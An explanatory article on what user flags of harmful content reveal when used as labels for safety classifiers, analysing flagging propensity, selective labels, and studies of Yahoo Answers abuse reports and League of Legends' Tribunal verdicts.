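# User flags as labels for AI safety classifiers: what reports of harmful content do and do not reveal

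## How a flag becomes a label

Flagging, which many platforms call reporting, is how ordinary users complain to a social media company about a post or an account. The user presses a button, usually picks a reason from a menu, and submits the complaint. Almost every site that hosts users' posts has such a button, and the companies that run the large sites have stored years of complaints.

Many of the same companies run safety classifiers, which are models that score how likely a piece of content, written by a person or an AI system, is to be harmful or to break a policy. The company decides what happens at each score. It might delete posts that score above 0.95 and send other posts above 0.6 to a human moderator. Developers build the model from examples labeled "abusive" or "not abusive" rather than writing its rules by hand, and they adjust it until its scores match the labels as closely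 as they can manage. If a kind of content is mistakenly labeled abusive, the model will tend to score it as abusive too.

Good labels are expensive, mainly because most posts are fine. If 2% of posts are abusive, paid readers have to go through about 50,000 randomly chosen posts to find 1,000 abusive ones. Flags cost the developer almost nothing. They are also current, since a new scam or slur can draw complaints the day it appears, well before anyone has updated the paid readers' instructions. And they come from people who saw the content in context. The target of a harassment campaign may recognise an innocent-looking phrase as her old address, which a contractor reading it in a spreadsheet cannot. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, made a similar argument in a 2023 statement republished by WiredGov, saying that people still matter for spotting harmful content that is ambiguous and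 hard for automated systems to detect.

A flag records that somebody complained about a piece of content. It doesn't establish that the content broke the platform's written rules (a policy violation) or that it hurt anyone. Those two judgements also differ, because plenty of content harms people without breaking any rule. How well a flag can stand in for either one depends on what happens between someone posting the content and the flag entering the database.

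### One flag, step by step

Take a comment under a video that mocks a stranger's accent, and a user who might flag it.

A user has to see a comment before she can flag it, and ranking systems and privacy settings largely determine who sees it. An offensive joke posted in a closed group of people who enjoy such jokes may never reach anyone who minds, and then no one will flag it, however nasty it is.

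A user who has seen the content then has to object to it. Zhang, Montague and Jhaver (*Cleaning Up the Streets*, 2023) interviewed 25 people who had recently flagged something, and all of them said they relied on their own sense of right and wrong. Only two had consulted a platform's rules. So a flag starts with the user's moral judgment, usually before anyone has checked the content against the platform's policy.

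Most people who see potentially harmful content don't report it. In Ofcom's *Online Nation 2023 Report* (2023), 20% of UK adults said that they had pressed a report or flag button, or marked the item as junk, the last time they saw such content. Among 13 to 17-year-olds, the figure was 10%. The adult figure probably overstates flagging on social media, because it includes marking emails as junk, and scams and phishing were reported most often. Ofcom's *Experiences of using online services* (2024) describes the survey behind these figures, which goes to more than 7,000 UK internet users twice a year. The survey relies on people's memories, so its results may differ from what they actually did.

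In Ofcom's *Online Nation Report 2025*, 35% of adults who had met a potential harm had reported, complained about or flagged the most recent one. The figure in 2023 was 20%, but the rise is weak evidence that people now flag more, because the category was worded differently and the share of adults who took any action was 60% in both years. The figure for children has hardly changed. In December 2025 the trade outlet Advanced Television gave Ofcom's figure for 11 to 17-year-olds who reported harmful content as 11%. In a chart of later Ofcom data, Lisbon Council's *Children aged 11-17 Response to Exposure to Harmful Content*, 47% of that age group ignored it or scrolled past.

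Whether users act on harmful content varies with their age and the type of content. In Ofcom's 2023 survey, 66% of people over 55 took some action after their latest encounter, against 49% of those aged 18 to 24. About a quarter of all respondents had scrolled past the last harmful thing they saw, but the share was 40% for content promoting excessive dieting or exercise and 35% for content relating to eating disorders. A developer who relies on flags to detect pro-anorexia posts will therefore start with too few examples. Among adults who had done nothing in 2025, 47% told Ofcom that the harm was not serious enough, 21% thought that acting would not help, and 10% did not know what to do.

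If the user in the example decides to complain, she has to find the report button. *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms* (Shim and Jhaver, 2024) compares two designs. Reddit puts a report button below each post and asks the user to choose one of 14 kinds of violation, while X puts the option in a drop-down menu at the post's corner and then takes the user through several steps. Such differences can greatly affect how many people report. In a randomised trial that Ofcom ran on a mock video platform, about 1% of participants reported the potentially harmful content under the ordinary design, even though roughly one in four pressed "dislike". A more prominent flag icon raised reporting to 4%, and also prompting people who had disliked or commented on a video raised it to 11%. Changing only the interface therefore produced roughly ten times as many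 reports, though people testing a mock-up have little at stake, so the levels may not carry over to a real service.

After pressing the flag button, a user may have to choose a reason from a menu. *What is a flag for?* (Crawford and Gillespie, 2014) describes the menus of the time. On Vine, a short-video service, users could only press the button. Tumblr offered "Spam", "Harassment" and "No Thanks". YouTube had nested menus, a field for the moment in the video where the material appeared, and a text box of 500 characters. A menu adds information because the user has to name the kind of violation she thinks she has seen, but she has to use the platform's categories. The people Zhang and colleagues interviewed made up their minds first and then looked for the nearest category. For the accent joke, that might be racism, harassment or bullying, and two users with the same objection could easily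 choose differently. The stored reason is therefore weaker evidence of the type of harm than the flag is that someone objected.

Complaints join a queue, and the platform decides which to review first. According to Crawford and Gillespie, YouTube immediately reviewed anything flagged as "sexual content involving minors" because of its legal obligations, and might review nudity before drug abuse. It had also begun to let selected "super flaggers", including a counter-terrorism unit of London's Metropolitan Police, report up to 20 videos at a time. Whether a complaint gets a careful look, and how soon, therefore depends partly on which category the user picked and who the user is.

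A moderator or a model then reviews the flagged post, which filters out many bad complaints. But the reviewer is deciding whether the post should stay up, which is closely related to whether it broke the rules but not the same question. In 2009, YouTube's staff judged that the video of the shooting of Neda, an Iranian woman caught up in street protests, violated the site's rules on violence, but they kept it up because it was newsworthy. A developer who treats "kept" as "not violating" gets the wrong label for that video.

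The platform ends up storing a row in a table with the post, the time, the reason chosen from the menu, and perhaps the decision that followed. The row doesn't record how strongly the user felt or what she knew about the situation. It also leaves out the people who read the post without flagging it, except as part of a view count if the platform keeps one.

### What a flag can mean

Crawford and Gillespie centre their essay on how little information a flag carries, and argue that flags are "a thin form of communication". A user can object, but she cannot express how much she objects, dispute the rule itself, or report that a post is troubling but should stay up. People flag content because it offends them, but also to prank a friend, hurt a business rival, settle a score from elsewhere, or take part in an organised campaign, and the platform often cannot tell which. The absence of a flag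 is also ambiguous. Someone who watched a video without flagging it may have approved of it or not cared, but she may also have hated it and not bothered to flag it, thought that nobody would listen, or believed on principle that the site should not remove things.

In their opening case, a Facebook user posted a still of two men kissing, from the British soap opera *EastEnders*. Several people flagged it as graphic sexual content and Facebook took it down, then restored it and apologised after a public row. Before the apology, anyone building training data from flags and review decisions would have labelled the kiss as confirmed graphic sexual content.

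Crawford and Gillespie were writing about public legitimacy and disputing the claim that platforms merely carry out their communities' wishes. They worked from interfaces and publicised disputes, and did not try to estimate what proportion of flags are insincere. A developer could reply that signals that are weak individually are often useful in large numbers, as with star ratings for a restaurant. This is true of flags if those made as pranks or out of grudges are spread more or less evenly across all posts, because they then add noise but no bias. It is not true if some kinds of harmless post attract more of these flags than others, as happens when people flag political opponents more readily than allies or when a group tries to silence someone with false reports.

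Interviews by Zhang and colleagues provide limited evidence about why people flag. Most of the 25 participants belonged to marginalised groups, and all had flagged recently. None admitted to misusing flags, which the researchers attributed partly to a wish to look good. The participants described mostly public-spirited motives. More than half thought that every user had a duty to flag, and several compared it to picking up litter. They flagged to protect children, relatives or strangers, and used blocking to protect themselves.

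Some flags, however, came at a friend's request. Participants described messages asking a whole group chat to report a post. Most said they would look at the post and decide for themselves, but one said, "I might flag the post without even checking it." Ten flags on one post may therefore reflect one person's opinion, with the other nine people flagging it as a favour. A developer who treats the number of flags as a measure of severity will misjudge such a post, even though nobody flagged it in bad faith.

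Participants had different ideas about what happens after a flag. Two were confident that platforms fully automated removal, another thought that moderators only checked automated decisions, and several assumed that staff investigated each complaint. Many believed that more flags made removal more likely. One participant "liked" offensive posts in the hope that they would spread, collect more flags and be reviewed sooner, so it would be wrong to treat those likes as approval. When a post stopped appearing in their own feeds, three participants assumed that it had been removed, although the platform had not notified them.

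Some people stop flagging content that they expect the platform to ignore. One woman saw a post claiming that a victim of sexual assault was lying. She thought it should be removed but did not flag it, because she expected Twitter to treat it as an opinion. Another participant had learned to "pick and choose" after many flags led to nothing. This reaction is easy to understand given Ofcom's larger survey, in which 53% of people who had reported or complained about something said that nothing had happened yet, and 18% said that the content had come down. If users adjust in this way, a platform that neglects some type of abuse will receive fewer flags about it over time, and a classifier trained on those flags will find less of it. The interviews cannot establish how large this effect is.

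Shim and Jhaver tested 54 versions of a reporting form on 2,936 people in the United States, varying the menu of violations, the display of the platform's guidelines, the text box and the information about who reviews the complaint. A text box made people feel that they had more of a voice, and visible guidelines made the process seem more transparent, but the experiment was not designed to test whether the resulting flags were more accurate. People do explain themselves at length in public replies. Perez, Song and Hong, in *Analyzing the language of rejection*, trained models to recognise Reddit replies that call out hate speech, and the best model was 81% accurate. They call these replies "flagging messages", but the replies are posted publicly and not submitted through the report button.

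### Flagging propensity

A little probability makes it possible to state exactly what a classifier learns from flags. Write x for the features of a post that the classifier has access to, such as its words and images. The flagging propensity is the probability that a post draws a flag. Call it e1(x) for violating posts with features x, and e0(x) for harmless posts with the same features. ("Harmless" here is shorthand for "breaks no rule".) Every post is either violating or not, so the overall chance of a flag is

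P(flag|x) = P(violating|x)·e1(x) + P(not violating|x)·e0(x)

A developer wants to estimate P(violating|x), but a model trained to predict flags estimates P(flag|x), which multiplies the effect of the post's content by the effect of its audience's behaviour.

Suppose two types of abuse are equally common among a platform's 100,000 posts. Type A might be crude insults in public threads, which more people report than type B.

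| Kind of post | Posts | Share flagged | Flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse, type A | 1,000 | 40% | 400 |
| Abuse, type B | 1,000 | 5% | 50 |
| Harmless | 98,000 | 0.5% | 490 |
| All posts | 100,000 | 0.94% | 940 |

Two standard measures of the quality of these flags are precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are truly violating, which is 450 out of 940, or about 48%. Recall is the share of truly violating posts that users flagged, which is 450 out of 2,000, or 22.5%. Precision is low because there are so many harmless posts, even though a type A post is 80 times as likely to be flagged as a harmless one. The same effect would appear on any platform where abuse is rare, even if nobody flagged in bad faith.

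A classifier that learned these patterns perfectly would give type A posts a score of 0.40, type B posts 0.05 and harmless posts 0.005. If the platform removes every post that scores above 0.10, it will take down all the type A posts and none of the type B posts.

In this example, the platform could catch both types by lowering its threshold to 0.02, because type B still scores above the harmless posts. That stops working if users flag some harmless posts more often than type B. Suppose many people dislike 1,000 of the 98,000 harmless posts, though these break no rule, and users flag 10% of them. The other 97,000 draw the remaining 390 flags. There are still 940 flags in total, with the same precision and recall. But the classifier now scores the disliked posts at 0.10, twice as high as type B, so any threshold low enough to catch type B also catches them.

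Type B posts could be less likely to be flagged than type A posts, even if users find both equally upsetting, because type B circulates in smaller groups. Suppose each viewer of an abusive post of either type has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of flagging it. A post with n viewers then gets at least one flag with probability 1 − 0.999^n, which is about 39% for 500 viewers and about 5% for 50.

Scarce and noisy flags are a smaller problem than they seem, so long as the propensities are the same for every kind of post. With constant e1 and e0 the formula becomes

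P(flag|x) = e0 + (e1 − e0)·P(violating|x)

and if violating posts draw more flags than harmless ones, a higher chance of violation always means a higher chance of a flag. The scores come out too low, but they put posts in the right order, and a developer can live with that. The damage comes from propensities that vary with x.

Could the developer correct for the variation? Rearranging the general formula gives

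P(violating|x) = (P(flag|x) − e0(x)) / (e1(x) − e0(x))

so anyone who knew both propensities could recover the right answer. The flags alone do not contain them. If users flag 5% of some group of posts, the whole group may be abuse that people mostly overlook, or it may be entirely harmless and unpopular, and the flag rate is identical. To find out, somebody has to review posts from that group that nobody flagged.

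### Training, evaluation and review

Companies put flags to three different uses, and errors in the flags do different damage in each.

A developer can use flags as training labels by labeling every flagged post abusive and every other post harmless. In the example, this mislabels 490 harmless posts as abusive and 1,550 abusive posts as harmless. If moderators check the flagged posts first and judge them correctly, the 490 errors are removed but the 1,550 remain. The developer could instead train only on the posts that moderators reviewed. Those labels would all be correct if the moderators were right, but 400 of the 450 abusive examples would be type A, and the harmless examples would all be posts that somebody complained about, which are hardly typical of harmless posts. Statisticians call these selective labels because they exist only for items that someone chose to review. Nothing is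 known about the other 99,060 posts.

Flags can also serve as evaluation labels, the answers against which a team tests a finished classifier. The error is harder to notice here. If a team tests the classifier that catches all of type A and none of type B on the flagged posts that moderators confirmed as abusive, it finds 400 of the 450, a recall of 89%. Its real recall is 1,000 out of 2,000, or 50%. Users did not flag most of the posts it misses, so the test omits them too. A team that trains and tests on the same stream of complaints could therefore see its scores improve for years without learning that type B exists.

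Flags can be much less accurate and still be useful for choosing which posts people should review. Moderators who read the 940 flagged posts will find 450 violations, compared with about 19 in 940 posts picked at random. A mistaken flag takes up some of a moderator's time, but the moderator still decides whether the post breaks the rules. In 2014, Crawford and Gillespie described YouTube as relying exclusively on user reports to trigger reviews. By the first quarter of 2023, according to company figures cited by Ofcom, automated detection accounted for 94% of the videos YouTube removed, and user reports accounted for less than 6%, or about 360,000 videos.

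In practice, data collected for one use gets reused for another. A platform collects flags to fill a review queue and keeps the moderators' decisions for its records. Later, another team looking for training data finds a large table of posts and verdicts, with no indication that it includes only posts that users flagged.

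## Yahoo Answers: ten million abuse reports checked by moderators

Yahoo Answers was a website where people answered strangers' questions on almost any subject. It had about 25 million users in 2010, according to Kellogg Insight's *Product Q&A Forums Hold a Lot of Promise* (2022), and closed in May 2021. In *The Social World of Content Abusers in Community Question Answering*, Kayes, Kourtellis and colleagues (2015) analysed a sample of 10 million abuse reports from 2012 and 2013. Three of the five authors worked at Yahoo's research lab, and the team had data that outsiders rarely get: which flags Yahoo upheld, who followed whom, and which of 1.5 million active users lost their accounts. They concluded that users mostly flagged posts that broke the rules, but that the number of flags a person received poorly predicted whether Yahoo would suspend them.

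### How the site handled a report

To report a question, answer or comment, a user clicked a flag beside it and chose whether it violated the community guidelines, which banned spam, insults and rants, or the terms of service, which covered violations such as harassment, fraud and harm to minors. The site capped the number of questions and answers a user could post in a day, but not the number of reports, and Kayes and colleagues write that Yahoo did not penalise mistaken reports. They also write that human inspectors verified each report before Yahoo deleted the post.

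Other descriptions give software a larger role. According to O'Reilly's *Case Study* of the site's moderation, staff were struggling to keep up with trolls and spammers in the summer of 2007. *Yahoo Answers Expands Community Moderation* (McGee, 2007) described Yahoo's response, a trial system that compared the trust levels of the reporter and the author, removed some posts automatically and left the rest to staff. *Trust based moderation* (Zaltzman and Le, 2017), a Yahoo patent, describes a similar method in which the result of an author's appeal could change the reporters' trust scores. In August 2013 a user's post, *Does Yahoo Answers have inconsitent policies?*, quoted a notice from Yahoo about answers deleted "by the community", which staff would review if the author appealed.

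None of this shows how Yahoo handled the reports in the study. But if software made some of the deletions, a "valid" flag in the data sometimes means only that Yahoo trusted the user who submitted it.

The rules also banned many harmless posts. In *How does the report abuse icon work?* (2011), a user complained that the site had deleted a question about what readers would do if they owned the Colts, an American football team, and had the first pick of new players. Others replied that asking for opinions counted as "chat", which the guidelines forbade. If they were right, the flag was valid even though the post was harmless. An upheld flag on this site is therefore much better evidence of a policy violation than of harm.

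### Were the flags valid?

Kayes and colleagues counted the flags each user had received and made, and how many of each Yahoo upheld. For both kinds of flag, they calculated the correlation between the total and the upheld number, which would be 1 if the two had an exact linear relationship and rose together, and 0 if they had no linear relationship.

| Counts compared for each user | Questions | Answers |
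|---|---|---|
| Flags received, and how many Yahoo upheld | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Flags made, and how many Yahoo upheld | 0.80 | 0.92 |

The authors conclude from these figures that the use of flags was "overwhelmingly correct". That is a claim about precision, the share of flags that are right, and a correlation can't establish it. Suppose Yahoo had upheld exactly one in ten of the flags against each user. People who received 10, 100 and 1,000 flags would then have had 1, 10 and 100 upheld. The correlation between flags received and flags upheld would be 1, even though 90% of the flags were wrong.

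Some correlation is also inevitable, because the upheld flags are a subset of all flags. A few very large counts can dominate the result. The busiest reporters on Yahoo Answers flagged tens of thousands of posts, while 54% of users flagged none.

The correlations are evidence against mass false reporting. If a group had filed thousands of false reports against certain accounts, those accounts would have had many flags but few upheld ones, which would have lowered the correlation for flags received. Small-scale false reporting, such as five false flags on someone who rarely posts, would hardly have affected it. The flags may well have been mostly valid, as the authors believe, but they argue from the correlations rather than from the share of flags that Yahoo upheld, which would be the direct evidence.

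They also found almost no correlation between the number of valid flags a user made and the number she received, and took this as a hint that good reporters do not post abuse. But a correlation near zero supports only a weaker conclusion, that knowing how often someone reports correctly helps very little in guessing how often she breaks the rules.

Kayes and colleagues write that users reported half of the bad posts within ten minutes of their appearing. Of the posts that Yahoo deleted after valid reports, about 97% were gone within a day and all were gone within three days. These figures leave out violations that nobody flagged, because "bad posts" here means posts that somebody reported and Yahoo then deleted. The ten-minute figure seems to come from a chart of the time from posting to deletion. If so, half of these posts were deleted within ten minutes, which would be very quick for human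 inspectors and would fit the accounts of automatic removal.

### From bad posts to bad users

A platform that knows which posts broke the rules might try to find abusive users by counting the flags on each user's posts. Yahoo suspended about 9% of the users in the study, and Kayes and colleagues used those suspensions as the ground truth for testing the flags. About 32% of users had at least one flag, and Yahoo suspended 16% of that group. For 1.5 million users, these percentages give roughly the following numbers.

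| Users | Number | Suspended | Share suspended |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one flag | 480,000 | 77,000 | 16% |
| No flags | 1,020,000 | 58,000 | 6% |
| All | 1,500,000 | 135,000 | 9% |

Flagged users were nearly three times as likely to lose their accounts as unflagged ones, so the flags carried some information. But a rule that suspended every flagged user would have been wrong in 84% of cases, by Yahoo's own standard. It would also have missed the suspended users whom nobody had flagged, about 40% of the total according to the paper.

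Yahoo suspended only about half of even the most flagged users. Among the 1% with the most flags, it suspended 52% of askers and 54% of answerers.

One problem with raw flag counts is that people who post more collect more flags. The correlation between the number of questions a user posted and the number of valid flags she received on them was 0.49, and for answers it was 0.37. Someone who writes thousands of decent answers will eventually break a rule or two, and a raw count can rank her above a spammer with ten posts.

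Kayes and colleagues corrected for this with what they call a deviance score. They fitted a straight line through the data for all users, predicting the number of valid flags from the number of posts, and subtracted the prediction from the actual number:

deviance(u) = Y(u) − Ŷ(u), where Ŷ(u) = α + βX(u)

Y(u) is the number of valid flags that user u received, X(u) is the number of posts the user made, and α and β are the intercept and slope of the fitted line. Each user gets one score for questions and another for answers. A positive score means the user received more valid flags than is usual for someone who posts that much.

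Take α = 0 and β = 0.02, which are invented values meaning that the typical user receives two valid flags per 100 answers.

| User | Answers | Valid flags | Expected flags | Deviance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 3,000 | 50 | 60 | −10 |
| Bob | 10 | 8 | 0.2 | 7.8 |
| Cat | 3,000 | 75 | 60 | 15 |

Ann has six times as many flags as Bob, but the score correctly ranks him as more deviant. The correction is only partial, because Cat scores higher than Bob even though just 2.5% of her answers drew a valid flag, against 80% of his. The score is a difference between two counts, and that difference can be much larger for users who post a lot. Dividing flags by posts would put Bob first, but it would also give the maximum score to anyone whose only post drew a flag.

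In the real data, the deviance score was moderately better than raw counts at identifying suspended users. Yahoo suspended about 64% of the top 1% of askers by deviance score and 65% of the top 1% of answerers, 11 or 12 percentage points more than with raw counts. It suspended about 30% of all users with a positive score. The score cannot identify the suspended users whom nobody flagged, because they all have negative scores, and the formula makes an unflagged spammer appear less deviant the more he posts.

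Many users with high deviance scores kept their accounts. Their questions drew 18 answers on average, compared with 4 for typical users and 9 for suspended ones. Their own answers won "best answer" at a lower rate than was usual on the site, but at a higher rate than those of suspended users. The authors suggest that these people asked conversational questions, though they did not examine the content. That would make sense if "chat" was both popular and against the rules. Questions with more answers may also have had more readers, any of whom could flag them. The deviance score adjusts for how much a person posts but not for how many people see the posts.

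### Who sees whom

Yahoo Answers users could follow one another, and their newsfeeds showed questions and answers from the people they followed. Kayes and colleagues used these links to measure the distance between each reporter and the person reported. A direct follower is one step away, and a follower's follower is two. About 75% of reports came from within five steps, compared with about 9% when the researchers reassigned the reports to users at random.

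They repeated the analysis with a second network, which linked people who had answered each other's questions. In that network, 94% of reports came from users within three steps of the person they reported, compared with about 10% at random. People also received more answers from users close to them in the follower network, so the same links seem to have influenced both who answered whom and who reported whom.

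According to the study, the likely reason is exposure, since people see more posts from those near them in the network. The study provides large-scale evidence for this part of flagging propensity. But the comparison with random assignment probably exaggerates the effect. Very active users post more, report more and have more links, which puts them close to many people whatever their newsfeeds show. People who keep answering each other's questions also have more chances to quarrel. Separating exposure from dislike would require records of who viewed each post, and the analysis used only who was linked to whom.

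One result from the same team fits the exposure account less well. *Privacy Concerns vs. User Behavior in Community Question Answering* (2015) reports that users with private settings had higher question deviance scores than users with semi-private ones. According to a Yahoo safety guide, these settings let people restrict who could see their content, so one might have expected private users to receive fewer flags. Perhaps the two groups posted different things.

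Low exposure could still explain why nobody flagged many of the suspended users. They had fewer followers, followed fewer people and posted less than users who kept their accounts. The authors suspect that some were spammers with no interest in the community, and that automatic filters or paid staff caught them. But suspension itself may partly explain their small followings and low activity, since a closed account can no longer post or gain followers.

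### A classifier with network features

Kayes and colleagues then trained a model to tell suspended users from the rest, whom they call "fair". It had 29 inputs, including numbers of posts and followers, best answers, flags made and received, and deviance scores. Four of the inputs were the question and answer deviance scores of a user's followers and of the people the user followed. They were included because linked users tended to have similar scores, though the correlation was weak, at 0.11 for questions and 0.13 for answers. A cluster of high scores might mean that a group of friends was abusive, or that one member of the group diligently reported the others.

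The best model combined many small decision trees. The researchers trained it on equal numbers of fair and suspended users, then tested it on 100,000 others in their natural proportions, about 91% fair and 9% suspended. It classified 83% of them correctly.

A model that called every user fair would have been right about 91% of them, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. The paper's precision of 97% and recall of 84% are also for finding fair users. The model caught 73% of suspended users and misclassified 16% of fair users as suspended. In a test set of 100,000, that means it correctly identified about 6,600 suspended users but misclassified about 15,000 fair ones, a precision of about 31%. Yahoo could have used such a list to decide whose posts to review, but suspending people based on it would have been reckless.

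The model found some suspended users whom nobody had flagged. If 60% of suspended users had flags and the model caught all of them, it would still have had to catch about a third of the others to reach 73% overall. It is less clear how much the network features contributed. The strongest predictors were flag counts and deviance scores, and using all 29 inputs improved accuracy by only about 4% over the four activity inputs, two of which were counts of flagged posts.

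### Suspension as the ground truth

All these results depend on treating Yahoo's suspensions as correct, but a suspension is a moderation decision that flags may have prompted. A valid flag led to a deletion, and repeated deletions could plausibly lead to a user losing her account. McGee reported in 2007 that people with low reputation scores risked removal from the site. The user who complained in 2013 also quoted a second notice threatening to delete the account of anyone who lost an appeal, although that user suspected a bug. To the extent that flags caused suspensions, the two would match even if the flags were unfair, and the figures of 52% and 64% overstate how well flags indicate abuse.

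The same problem affects the classifier. Its inputs include flags that may have led to the suspensions it was meant to identify, and the authors don't describe limiting the inputs to flags made before each suspension. The model may have partly reconstructed Yahoo's reasons for suspending people. Likewise, the deviance score's advantage over raw counts shows that it matched Yahoo's decisions more closely, but not necessarily that it was more accurate.

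Errors in the other direction, where abusive users escape flags, are harder to estimate. The study counts abusive users as fair if neither the community nor the staff noticed them, so the proportion of all abusive users who escaped flags could be well above 40%. But the 10 million reports were a sample, and some users who appear never to have been flagged may have been flagged in reports outside it. Only a review of randomly chosen accounts could have settled this.

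Other researchers later used the site's reports to build a labeled dataset. *From royals to vegans*, a study of provocative questions, identified over 400,000 troll questions by selecting those that users had reported and moderators had later deleted. Requiring both should have removed many mistaken flags. The dataset still leaves out every troll question that nobody reported.

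## League of Legends: player reports judged by a jury of players

League of Legends is an online game in which two teams, usually of five players each, try to destroy each other's base. A match lasts about half an hour, and most teammates are strangers the game has grouped by skill. One player who insults the others or loses on purpose can spoil the match. *Governance in League of Legends* (Kou and Nardi, 2014) reports that Riot Games, the developer, received thousands of complaints about disruptive behaviour almost every day. In May 2011 Riot opened the Tribunal, where experienced players judged reported players.

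The Tribunal's website displayed the complaints, the evidence and the verdicts, so researchers could copy them without Riot's help. *Exploring Cyberbullying and Other Toxic Behavior in Team Competition Online Games* (Kwak, Blackburn and Han, 2015) analysed 10.9 million reports, collected in April 2013, on 1.46 million players in North America, Western Europe and South Korea.

### From report to verdict

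After a match, a player could report each of the other players once, using a button beside each name on the scoreboard and choosing one of ten categories. Some categories covered speech, such as verbal abuse, and others covered play, such as "intentional feeding", which means dying on purpose and so making the other team stronger. Reports in the category for unskilled players never reached the Tribunal. Blackburn and Kwak (2014), in *STFU NOOB! Predicting Crowdsourced Decisions on Toxic Behavior in Online Games*, point out that players knew this and might pick a punishable category instead. A report of intentional feeding may therefore mean only that a teammate played badly.

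Riot opened a case against a player after a few hundred reports. It randomly chose up to five of the matches in which others had reported the player, removed the names, and showed reviewers the chat logs, the scoreboards, and the categories and comments from the reports. Between 100 and 150 reviewers voted to punish or pardon, and the majority decided. Punishments ranged from a week's ban to a permanent one.

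Riot limited how many cases a reviewer could judge in a day and set a minimum time for each. It also gave reviewers an accuracy score and a ranking. At first it paid them in the game's currency for each correct vote, an amount Blackburn and Kwak value at two cents. If "correct" meant agreeing with the final verdict, a reviewer who always voted to punish would have scored well, because most cases ended in punishment. These rewards may therefore have biased the jury toward punishment.

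### How many witnesses reported

An insult in the team chat reaches four teammates, and one in the chat open to both teams reaches nine other players. Yet the matches in the archive averaged 1.8 reports each, with a median of 1. Kwak and colleagues connect the low number of reports to the bystander effect, the tendency of people in a group to leave helping to others.

Every match in the data had at least one report, so the true reporting rate must have been lower still. If each of nine witnesses to an offence had an independent 16% chance of reporting it, about 21% of such offences would draw no report and never enter the archive, while the rest would average 1.8 reports. Dividing 1.8 by nine would then give an estimated reporting rate of 20% instead of 16%. The distortion is far worse for less conspicuous offences. If each witness had a 1% chance of reporting, 91% of offences would be missing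 from the archive.

But some players who witnessed the behaviour and didn't report it may not have thought anything was wrong. Matches with reports of intentional feeding (dying on purpose) drew 2.1 reports on average, compared with 1.6 for offensive names. Kwak and colleagues suggest that intentional feeding is a more concrete offence than most others.

Witnesses also reported more when someone asked them to. Feeding benefits the opposing team, so its players have little reason to report it. Kwak and colleagues took matches with reports of feeding or of assisting the enemy and checked whether the word "report" appeared in the chat open to both teams. When it did, the odds that an opponent had filed a report were 16.37 times as high.

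The figure of 16.37 is a ratio of odds, although the paper describes it as a probability 16.37 times higher. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If opponents filed reports in 5% of these matches without a request, the share with a request would be about 46%, roughly nine times as high. If the share without a request were 20%, the share with one would be about 80%, or four times as high.

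That is still a very large difference, though requests may not have caused all of it. Players may ask for reports mainly when the feeding is blatant, and opponents might have reported those cases anyway. The test also didn't distinguish who typed "report" or whom they meant, so the accused player could have been the one asking. But if requests caused much of the increase, the number of reports on a player depends heavily on whether somebody asked for them. Some of the people Zhang and colleagues interviewed had flagged posts at a friend's request, but here the requests seem to have worked on opponents, most of whom were strangers.

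### Teammates, opponents and defeats

Teammates filed most of the reports. In Western Europe, among matches with complaints of assisting the enemy, only teammates reported the accused in about 200,000, only opponents in about 12,000, and both in about 45,000. Teammates suffer most when a player assists the enemy, and they can read team messages that opponents can't. From April 2012, Riot switched off chat between teams by default in new installations, but even before the change, teammates had filed more complaints about language than opponents had.

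Offensive names were the exception. Everyone in the match can see a name, and it gives neither side an advantage. Opponents alone reported the name in 23,966 matches, and teammates alone did in 16,339. Kwak and colleagues conclude that people are more forgiving of their own side.

Part of this gap exists because a player has five opponents and only four teammates. If all nine were equally likely to report and did so independently, matches with reports only from opponents would be at least 1.25 times as common as matches with reports only from teammates. The actual ratio was 1.47, so loyalty has a modest effect at most. Controlled experiments would measure that effect better than this ratio does.

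Accused players had also lost well over half of the matches in which others reported them, although Riot tries to give each team an even chance. Those accused of intentional feeding or assisting the enemy had won fewer than 15%, which is unsurprising because those offences help the other team win. The link between insults and losing is harder to explain. Abuse may ruin a team's cooperation, losing may make people abusive, or losing players may report someone because they want somebody to blame.

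Kwak and colleagues expected many reports after a defeat to come from teammates who blamed the accused for losing, and predicted that jurors would pardon losing players more often than winning ones. Jurors pardoned losing players less often. This is evidence against dismissing reports after a defeat as frustration over losing. The evidence is weaker because jurors saw the scoreboard and may have held the defeat against the accused, as the teammates did.

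### How often the jury agreed

| Region | Players punished | Players pardoned | Share pardoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 477,383 | 112,930 | 19.1% |
| Western Europe | 559,449 | 90,966 | 14.0% |
| South Korea | 187,253 | 32,929 | 15.0% |

Jurors upheld the accusation in 81% to 86% of cases, depending on the region. The highest pardon rate in any category was 26.1%, for spamming in South Korea. These rates measure precision among players whom others had reported hundreds of times, based on a check of at most five matches each. They don't show how many individual reports were right.

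The figure may be much lower for single reports. Kocielnik, Li and colleagues studied a week of reports from the shooting game Call of Duty: Modern Warfare II in *Challenges in moderating disruptive player behavior in online competitive action games* (2024). About 11% of matches had a report. Moderators reviewed about 14% of the reports, and about 8% of the reviewed reports led to action. Riot's threshold can't explain the whole gap between 8% and 81%, because the games, the offences and the standards of proof also differ, and a moderator may lack the evidence to act on a true complaint. But a developer would take a serious risk by assuming from the Tribunal's record that four in five reports are valid.

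The Tribunal's verdicts also contain no information about recall. Suppose 200 abusive players and 40 innocent ones exceed the report threshold, and the jury judges them all correctly. It punishes 83% of the accused, whether 800 other abusive players stayed below the threshold or 80,000 did. Abusive players could easily stay below it if they played rarely or if their victims had given up on reporting.

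Verdicts varied by region as well as by behaviour. Jurors pardoned 17.1% of reports of verbal abuse and offensive language in South Korea, 14.3% in North America and 9.7% in Western Europe. Kwak and colleagues suggest that Korean jurors sympathised with players who berated a weak teammate, and link this to a local gaming custom of isolating the worst player in a group. They didn't test this explanation, and the cases may have differed between regions. Either way, a model trained on one region's verdicts may learn standards that jurors elsewhere would reject.

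### A classifier trained on verdicts

Blackburn and Kwak used the same archive to train a model that predicts whether the jury will punish or pardon. It had 534 inputs of three kinds. Most were match statistics, such as gold earned, damage dealt and a common measure of performance, (kills + assists) / (deaths + 1). The report inputs included how many teammates and opponents had complained and how many had added a comment.

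The chat inputs included the number of messages and a score for their tone. The score relied on a list of 1,034 English words whose pleasantness volunteers had rated from 1 to 9. It is the average rating of the listed words in a text, weighted by how often each appears:

v = Σ vᵢfᵢ / Σ fᵢ

Here vᵢ is the rating of word i and fᵢ is the number of times it appears. A player who used one word rated 8 and three rated 2 would score (8 + 6) / 4 = 3.5. The method is crude and counts a sarcastic "great player" as pleasant. Punished players averaged 5.73 and pardoned players 5.78, yet this score was the most useful input in the full model.

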